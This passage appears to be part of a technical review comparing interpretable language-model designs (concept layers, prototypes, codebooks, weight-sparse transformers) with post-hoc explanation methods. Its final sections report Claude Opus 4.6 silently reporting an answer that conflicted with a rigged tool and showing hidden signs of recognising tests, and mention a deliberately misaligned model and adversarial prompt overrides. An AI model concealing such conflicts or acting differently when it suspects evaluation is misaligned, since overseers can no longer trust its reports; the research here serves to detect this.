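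### Suppressing a concept

To suppress a concept, the software subtracts the concept's direction and also changes the output logits. Subtraction alone, with strength s, would change the logit of token v by −s·a_v, where a_v = e_c · W_v is the alignment between the concept and the token. This would raise the logits of tokens with negative alignment. When Guide Labs tried subtraction alone on a concept for academic and commercial publishing, it promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

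The gated version subtracts s·ReLU(a_v) instead, which leaves tokens with a negative alignment unchanged. The table shows three tokens with s = 1. The last two columns give their probabilities, assuming the three tokens start with equal logits and make up the whole vocabulary.

| Alignment with the concept | Change, plain | Change, gated | Probability, plain | Probability, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
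| 2 | −2 | −2 | 2% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 47% |
| −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 80% | 47% |

Plain subtraction gives most of the probability to a token only because the token points away from the concept. The gate prevents this.

The gated subtraction does not adjust for context, so in the earlier phishing example, suppressing "fishing" would also lower the logit for "lure", which a good answer might need.

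### How well Steerling-8B responds

Guide Labs tested amplification on 72 random concepts. The model generated 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and a language model judge rated the concept's presence and the text's quality, each from 0 to 2. A concept rating of 1 means weak or indirect evidence. The harmonic mean of the two ratings a and b, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either rating is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
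|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training run, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After the second stage, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text's quality was 39 per cent lower than with prompting and 12 per cent lower than with no steering. After the second stage of training, steering almost matched the earlier model's overall score for prompting. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives no prompting score for the later model, which may also have become better at following prompts.

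The steering losses seem to explain only part of the improvement. In a shorter experiment, ordinary further training raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21 and left the quality of the steered text almost unchanged at 0.99. Adding the steering losses mainly improved quality, which rose to 1.14, while the concept score rose only to 1.24.

The harmonic means in the table also hide some failures, because Guide Labs averaged each score over all the texts before combining them. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, even though each text fails on one measure. When Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each text separately, the later model's score fell from 1.15 to 0.96.

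An earlier test by Nguyen used 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality by 16 per cent, from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that there is no serious trade-off between the two. But a concept score of 0.783 is still below the level for weak evidence of the concept, and the test did not compare steering with prompting.

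### Prompting and steering vectors in other models

Prompting has also been hard to beat in ordinary language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and directions from sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the finding about autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to select and name the autoencoder's features, steering came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights. Poor steering with an autoencoder may therefore come from choosing the wrong features.

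The broadest recent comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No method that changes hidden states expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

The table gives some of their results for the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters. All three measures are scored from 0 to 2, and the table shows how each score changed compared with the model without steering. "Relevance" is how well the reply addresses the user's instruction.

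| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned direction, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS (learned direction) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, but it reduced relevance by more than four times as much. Difference in means did worse than prompting on every measure. Methods that learn a direction generally had a better balance than those that take one from averages or existing features. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training gives feedback on how the direction affects the output.

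Side effects also tended to be larger when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. Relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods in that comparison, including prompting, although the output of most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly.

Guide Labs argues that Steerling-8B is better suited to steering than ordinary models because its directions do not have to be estimated. Estimated directions do vary with the procedure. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors trained on the same datasets with different types of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. For some pairs of vectors, one tended to work on the examples where the other did not.

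This argument for built-in directions is reasonable, but no one has tested it directly. The 23 methods do not include a concept layer, and the Steerling-8B benchmark compares steering only with prompting. Researchers could estimate a difference-in-means direction for each of the 72 concepts in Steerling-8B and compare it with the concept's own vector at the same text quality. The existing scores from the two studies are not comparable because the studies used different models and prompts, and the Steerling-8B scores leave out relevance.

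### When conditional generation is the better choice

For most requests to a model that follows instructions well, prompting is a better choice than steering concepts. It usually degrades the text less, and it lets users ask for things that no concept list contains, such as a polite refusal that mentions last week's delivery. Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity* concedes that users can often get the effect of amplifying a concept by changing the prompt.

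A conditional model also makes sense when the developer has reliable labels and only needs the output. At 150 million parameters, both conditional protein models predicted amino acids better than CB-pLM. But the developer should check that changing a tag changes the output, since low perplexity does not show this. If only one property matters, a specialised model such as LaMBO-2 may do better than either design.

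A concept unit is more useful than a tag when the rest of the input conflicts with the request. For example, when a model fills gaps in a protein, most of the protein stays visible and may outweigh a tag. A concept unit also lets a user check the model's estimate of an attribute before changing it, and set the strength of the change with a number. A drug designer can see the model's estimate of how water-repelling an antibody is, find the amino acids responsible, and then lower the value.

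Nguyen adds that users can override a system prompt with adversarial inputs. A developer who controls the concept values can stop users from changing them, which is an advantage when the aim is to prevent certain output. However, Sun and colleagues' chatbot failed to follow its setting in about one in eleven replies, and Steerling-8B's benchmark scores measure how well it adds concepts, not how reliably it keeps them out.

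## Readable components that need no list of concepts

A concept layer lets users read, correct or steer only the concepts on its list. Steerling-8B also has unlabelled units, but they only supplement its list. Other designs use no list and instead restrict how the network computes, so that only a few parts are active or the parts add up in a simple way. A person works out afterwards what each part stands for.

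### Matching image parts and adding up pixels

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. The backbone turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The next layer holds prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same kind. For each prototype, the network finds the most similar region in the image, and a linear layer turns these similarities into class scores. Training also moves each prototype onto the vector of the nearest training patch, so a user can look at that patch. For example, if a region has a similarity of 0.9 to a patch showing a red crown, and the weight for one species is 2, the match adds 1.8 points to that species' score.

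The user sees which two patches match but not why. The patches may share a colour, an outline or a blur in the background. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, note that these explanations are fragile when similar vectors do not correspond to similar pictures. Patches may still be easier to judge than words. In Enouen and Galhotra's debugging study, students agreed more often about patches in PIP-Net, a later model in this family, than about named concepts.

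B-cos networks explain a prediction through its pixels. Gao and colleagues, in their survey of built-in interpretability, give the formula that Böhle and colleagues proposed in 2022. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

‖x‖ · |c|^B · sgn(c)

where c is the cosine of the angle between w and the input x. An ordinary linear unit computes w · x, which equals ‖x‖ · c, so the B-cos unit's output is the ordinary one multiplied by |c|^(B−1). The output can reach ‖x‖ only if w points in the same direction as x. Training therefore has to turn the weights towards patterns in the images to get high scores.

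For a given input, the factor |c|^(B−1) is a fixed number, so the unit acts as a linear function of x. If every layer has this form, the layers' matrices multiply into a single matrix W(x), and each class score is an exact sum of pixel contributions. A user can display these contributions as an image to see which regions raised the score.

However, the matrix holds only for that one input. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, all of it from the first entry of x. Yet setting the second entry to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Contributions that sum exactly to the output therefore don't show what would happen if part of the picture changed. They also don't identify a concept, since a bright patch over a bird's chest could reflect its stripes or its colour. Wang and colleagues extended the design to text in 2025 by converting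 pretrained language models and fine-tuning them.

### Several vectors for each word

Backpack models, from Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give each word in the vocabulary 16 vectors. To predict the next word, the model adds up the vectors of all the words so far:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th vector of word xⱼ, and αₗⱼ is a non-negative weight. A standard transformer computes the weights from the whole text, but each word's vectors are the same in every text. A final linear layer converts o into logits.

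A reader can therefore list the words that a vector makes more likely and know that it makes those same words more likely wherever it appears. Hewitt and colleagues call these sense vectors, although the vectors do not match dictionary senses. For "science", one vector makes "fiction" and "literacy" more likely, another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled".

Vector 10 of many job titles carried a gender stereotype. Suppose that, for "nurse", it has a weight of 0.3 and scores "she" 4 points above "he". It then adds 1.2 to the gap between their logits, which multiplies the ratio of the probability of "she" to that of "he" by about 3.3. The researchers measured the bias in short prompts such as "My CEO said that" by dividing the larger of the two pronouns' probabilities by the smaller, so a model with no preference would score 1. Setting vector 10 to zero for the job titles reduced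 the average score from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each job brought it to 2.16. In a comparable transformer, removing an estimated gender direction from the job title's vector reduced the score only from 7.02 to 6.72.

The largest model in the study has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million compute the weights. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, so the readable vectors required about a third more parameters. It did better on a test of long-range context (37.5 per cent against 34.9) but worse on a test of grammar (76.3 against 81.9).

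A user can see that vector 10 of "nurse" had a large weight in a sentence, but not why the transformer gave it that weight. Some vectors also lack a clear theme. One for "science" raises the scores of "religion", "hydra" and the fragment "rology". Hewitt and colleagues say that no architecture, including the Backpack, is inherently interpretable. They are also unsure whether the design will work in much larger models.

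### Hidden states made from a fixed set of codes

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) restrict the vectors inside a trained model by inserting a codebook, a learned table of vectors called codes, at each layer. They then fine-tune the whole model. Each layer compares its output with every code, picks the k most similar, and passes on their sum in place of the output. A code is either on or off, so it can't carry extra information in small differences of strength the way the soft concept values did in the handwritten-digit experiment.

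To interpret a code, a person reads the passages where it is active. In a 410-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia articles, researchers looked for codes that were active for more than half the words in a passage, and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They then forced these codes to be active while the model wrote. Football came up in 7.5 per cent of texts normally, 47.5 per cent when they replaced one active code in each affected codebook, and 95 per cent when they replaced every active code in those codebooks. They counted mentions with a simple word-based classifier, which doesn't measure whether the texts still read well.

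The restriction lowers accuracy by a fair amount. With eight active codes in each codebook, the 410-million-parameter model predicted the next token correctly 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did as well as the eight-code model. Allowing 64 codes raised accuracy to 48.4 per cent but gives a person many more codes to read.

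The same conflict appears in an artificial task, in which the model had to learn which of 100 numbered states could follow which. Individual codes identified the states with 97.1 per cent precision, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. But this model, which used one code at a time, made valid moves only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the original network. With 128 codes at a time, the figure rose to 96 per cent.

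Codes can also be on at unexpected words. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting was on at the word "the" but not at "quarrel" right after it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby words and retrieves it when needed. Someone who judged the code only by the words where it is on could easily misname it. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes how codes behave in larger models as an open question.

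### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A neuron with thousands of incoming connections is hard to understand even if its output looks meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore trained language models with very few connections on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

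The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one, called a circuit. To find it, they switched off as many components as possible by fixing them at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, which a person can read as a short algorithm, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head (a component that copies information between positions) uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

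Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, so the same depth gives a smaller average in a longer list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists properly when the lists were long. Predicting an unfamiliar error is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a diagram of it would be. Similarly capable ordinary models also failed on long nested lists.

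But a small circuit can also misrepresent the model. In the 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model should follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 components reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn such a rule. The search had apparently assembled the circuit from parts that the model used for other purposes.

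In a more realistic task, the model chose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. All the examples in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did that, and when both people had the same gender they gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81 per cent on average. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori adds that switching components off by setting them to zero, instead of to their averages as OpenAI did, may have made the circuits less faithful.

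Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They remove the weight, find the passages where predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raised the error by 0.0040 and restoring it under the rule lowers the error by 0.0034, the rule recovers 85 per cent of the effect. A good rule must recover at least 75 per cent, while restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25 per cent. The rule must also work on new text and apply to no more than half the positions.

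By this test, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's had a reliable explanation, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation.

A related design limits active neurons instead of connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block can be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. These predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model that reached the same prediction error with only an eighth as many neurons.

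The main obstacle to larger weight-sparse models is the computation they require. OpenAI's models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the same limit as unresolved. OpenAI's researchers do not expect to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building smaller models to study, or training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

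### Predictions tied to training text

PRISM, the design in *Prototype Language Models*, uses prototypes in a language model. In ProtoPNet, each prototype has a weight for every class. If a language model treated each token as a class, 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would require about 823 million weights. Ley and colleagues instead place the prototypes in the same space as the hidden state and reuse the model's final layer. This design adds only 26 million parameters to their largest model.

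For each token, PRISM finds the prototypes most similar to the hidden state z, multiplies each prototype pᵢ by its similarity aᵢ, and adds them up. A residual r holds the rest of z. With W as the final layer, the logits are

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

As in Steerling-8B, the sum is exact whatever the prototypes contain. Two clustering losses give the prototypes their meaning. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state in a batch of training text, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype. The prototypes remain averages of similar contexts, whereas ProtoPNet's become copies of single examples.

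In one example, the model has to continue a children's story after reading that something broken "can be fixed with a little". One prototype supports "bit", a second supports "help" and "work", and a third supports "love", "care" and "effort". For each prototype, the reader can look up training passages with similar hidden states.

The clustering losses made prototypes much easier to read and barely increased prediction error. In a model with 124 million parameters, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest training context rose from 0.18 to 0.99, while prediction error rose from 1.244 to 1.251. Just before a mention of a birthday cake, the leading prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, but "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. Adding prototypes to an already trained model worked less well, with a similarity of at most 0.47.

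Ley and colleagues also removed each part of the hidden state in turn. Removing the prototypes raised the error by 8.1, and removing the residual raised it by 0.64. The model depends mostly on the prototypes, but it also depends on the residual, since an increase of 0.64 nearly doubles perplexity. The same test on Steerling-8B would show how much that model depends on its named concepts.

The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters. Trained on one collection of web text, it matched an ordinary model after 10 billion tokens, averaging 49.0 per cent on seven benchmarks against 48.9. On a second collection, it averaged 47.3 per cent against the ordinary model's 49.7, and needed 50 billion tokens to catch up.

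Users can also suppress prototypes. A keyword search flagged 86 of the 16,384 as sexual, and subtracting their contributions reduced the average rating for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. The rating for text quality hardly changed. These results are not comparable with Steerling-8B's steering scores, which are for adding concepts, not removing them.

PRISM explains only the last step of a prediction. It shows which prototypes supported a word but not how the backbone produced a hidden state close to them. As with Steerling-8B, the retrieved passages may not have affected the prediction. Ley and colleagues estimate influence separately, about 470 times faster than a standard method, but their estimate covers only effects through the prototypes, and retraining without a passage could also change the backbone.

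### Who supplies the meaning

| Design | What training enforces | Who names the parts | Largest model in its main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | Units match labels from a list | The designer, beforehand | 8 billion parameters |
| PRISM | Prototypes stay close to training contexts | A language model, afterwards | 1.6 billion |
| Codebook features | Few codes are on at once | The reader, afterwards | 410 million |
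| Backpack | Each word's vectors are the same in every text | The reader, afterwards | 170 million |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Few connections remain | The reader, afterwards | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

When a designer names a concept beforehand, the name sets a standard for judging the unit. If the "bone spur" unit is on for a knee without spurs, the unit is wrong. Codes and prototypes are named afterwards, so if a code labelled "fighting" comes on at the word "the", the label may be wrong instead, and the reader can choose another. Such labels therefore need to be tested on new examples, as in the test for single weights. The labels that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote for PRISM's prototypes were not tested this way. Ley and colleagues describe them as a convenience for browsing.

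Readers can find concepts in these components that few designers would have listed, such as "completes a place name after San", which is one of PRISM's prototypes, or a value that separates single from double quotation marks. Hewitt and colleagues found a vector that stores gender stereotypes about jobs, which they had not specified in advance, and could then reduce its effect.

However, a network that learns its own parts may not have a separate part for a concept somebody needs. A radiologist who wants to correct the model's value for bone spurs needs a single value that stands for them, and the network may spread that information over several parts or mix it with something else. A concept layer is better for such corrections, provided that its unit for bone spurs has passed the tests for leakage. But when the aim is to find out what a model has learned, a fixed list of concepts can hide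 some of it.

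## Built-in concepts compared with explanations made after training

Developers train most models without a concept layer, so explaining these models' answers requires studying the finished network. Post-hoc methods do this without changing the model or lowering its accuracy. Researchers disagree about how often the explanations describe the calculation that produced the answer.

### The main post-hoc methods

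A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a score. It usually comes from the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

A probe tests whether a model's hidden states contain information about a concept. To test for stripes, for example, a researcher collects hidden states from pictures with and without stripes, then trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to tell them apart. If the classifier also works on new pictures, the hidden states contain information about stripes.

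Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also test whether the concept affects the answer. The vector points at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, the same direction that post-hoc concept bottleneck models use. The researcher calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". If it would for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, "stripes" scores 0.9 for that class. The method counts only the sign of the effect, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

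A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It learns a large collection of directions dⱼ and rebuilds each hidden state x from a few of them:

x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ

Most of the strengths zⱼ are zero for any one input. A person or a language model names each direction after reading the passages where it is active. Anthropic acknowledges that the output of such tools is still so complex that only trained researchers can interpret it.

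The newest methods train a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read directly, not opaque models with explanations attached. An explanation cannot match an opaque model on every input, because then it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which inputs those are.

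An explanation can also match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. American courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and said COMPAS was racially biased. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses only those two could produce similar scores. Rudin concludes that ProPublica had summarised COMPAS's predictions without showing how it calculates them.

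Saliency maps have a different fault. They show which part of an image mattered, but not how the network used it. Rudin gives two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the score for "Siberian husky" and the other the score for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

People are also more likely to make mistakes when they run complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one.

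Rudin disputes a common reason for accepting these drawbacks, the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She calls it a myth, at least for data that already consist of meaningful features. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS did. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while readable models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more.

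Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, and weaker for images because pixels are not meaningful features. A concept layer only partly meets her demand for interpretability, because its readable label predictor still depends on an opaque encoder. Her claim that explanations made after training must be wrong is also too broad. It applies to a simpler model that imitates the whole network, but a narrow statement such as "masking this word lowers the logit by 4" can be exactly true for one input.

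### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines the idea more precisely with five conditions. The table applies them to a linear probe and to a concept layer with a linear label predictor.

| Condition | What it requires | Probe | Concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable is part of the calculation that produces the output | No, the model never uses the probe's result | Yes |
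| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Not guaranteed | Yes, for the step from concepts to output |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of change | Usually not | Yes, if the new values resemble those in training |
| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the variable encodes | Needs testing | Needs testing, because of leakage |
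| Coverage | The explained variables supply at least a set share of the output, and the rest is reported | No, a probe measures no share of the output | Complete in a strict bottleneck, partial with a side channel |

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, both 1 for striped animals and 0 for others, and the score for "zebra" is three times the second entry. A probe that reads the first entry detects stripes perfectly. But for a striped animal, setting that entry to 0 leaves the zebra score at 3, so the probe reads an entry that the model doesn't use for this score. The edit also fails the validity condition, because it produces the hidden state (0, 1), which never occurred in training.

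If the model had a "stripes" unit with a weight of 3 instead, its explanation would predict that switching the unit off lowers the score by 3, and it would. Agreement means that the predicted change Δ̂ℓ in a logit differs from the observed change Δℓ by no more than a tolerance ξ:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

For an additive concept layer, ξ can be zero even when a concept's name doesn't fully describe what its unit encodes. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Its weight correctly predicts the effect of changing the unit, so it meets the first three conditions, but a reader would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sport.

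The conditions are a useful checklist, though Guide Labs designed its model to meet them. Whether a model meets them also depends on the chosen thresholds. For example, a model whose concepts supply a tenth of its output meets the coverage condition if the required share is a tenth.

Guide Labs also objects that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input. It argues that a concept layer reduces this problem because every training run uses the same list of concepts and adds them up in the same way. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the contribution of "fishing" to the same sentence could still be large in one run and small in another.

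### Looking for the same concepts in an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues tested whether linear probes could recover the concepts their bottleneck models had learned. They fitted the probes to the hidden states of ordinary networks trained on the same bird and knee tasks. They also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts without labels.

| Model | Bird concept error | X-ray concept error (RMSE) |
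|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 3.4% | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 3.4% | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 3.1% | 0.543 |
| Probe on an ordinary network | 9.3% | 0.680 |
| Probe on a self-explaining network | – | 0.676 |

The probe got about ten of the 112 bird concepts wrong per photograph, compared with about four for the bottleneck models. Anyone who wants to interact with a model through these particular concepts is therefore better off training it to predict them.

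The ordinary network apparently had much of the concept information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Each species has one fixed set of concept labels, so looking up the labels for the network's predicted species would give no concept errors for the 82.5 per cent of birds it identified correctly. If the predicted species differed from the right one on a fifth of the concepts for the other 17.5 per cent, the average error would be only 3.5 per cent.

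The comparison also favours the bottleneck models because concept training adjusted their whole encoder, while training the probe adjusted only one linear layer. With a better backbone, reading concepts from an already trained network can work well, as Debole and colleagues found with CLIP and 340 labelled bird photographs.

### Random baselines and a dead salmon

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but without labels it is hard to know whether they have found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested them on artificial data: vectors of 100 numbers built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were active often and others rarely, as in real language models.

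Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions. All four kinds of autoencoder captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent and the others found almost none, so the failure to find them depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

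Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. One baseline used random directions and learned only when to activate them. Another learned its directions but activated them at random. A third started with random directions that could move only a limited distance during training. The main tests used hidden states from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

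| Test | Random baselines | Trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the hidden states | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, from an automatic rating | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from single directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are less random than their name suggests, since each one still learns something. The third requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. An autoencoder with heavily restricted learning scores almost as well on these tests as a fully trained one, so a high score is little evidence that an autoencoder has learned something useful. But because the baselines also learn, the results don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing useful.

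*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests, all of which can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar false finding from a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance.

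If a researcher compared each of the 73,728 directions in an autoencoder used for Gemma with one concept, and accepted a 1 per cent risk of a false match each time, about 737 directions would match by chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

Concept layers need the same controls, since some linear concept models stayed accurate even with random strings as concepts.

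### Descriptions that helped audit a frontier model

The best practical argument for post-hoc methods is Anthropic's use of one to study Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, before its release. The method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns a hidden state into a few paragraphs of text.

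The method trains two language models together. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training reduces the squared distance

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both models start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that h comes from. They first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which lets them explain about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in hidden states. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, which raises the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

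Two models trained this way could develop a private code that only looks like ordinary language. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

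In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which trace the effects of sparse autoencoder features through the network, supported this account.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify information that affects the output. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the hidden state. The edit worked only about half the time, and when it did, the couplet usually ended with "mouse" or "house".

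Descriptions can reveal information that the model leaves out of its written answers, such as signs that it has recognised a conversation as a test (evaluation awareness). The descriptions contained these signs more often in test conversations than in ordinary use, even when the model's own text contained hardly any. Making the tests more realistic reduced the signs. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

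The descriptions' main weakness is that they contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods.

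The descriptions fail Guide Labs' nativeness condition, since Opus 4.6 never uses them. Their figures for explained variation don't show that they meet the coverage condition, because a small part of a hidden state can have a large effect on the output. The descriptions still helped the researchers trace a real fault to its source in the training data, a kind of result Guide Labs has not yet reported for Steerling-8B's concepts. In a separate test, AI agents that could read the descriptions were better than agents without them at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

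### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

A neuron in a transformer's feedforward layer computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the hidden state. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the need for autoencoders. They reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

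In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This open-weight model sends each token through a few of its many small networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of the neurons they examined had a single function or one dominant function.

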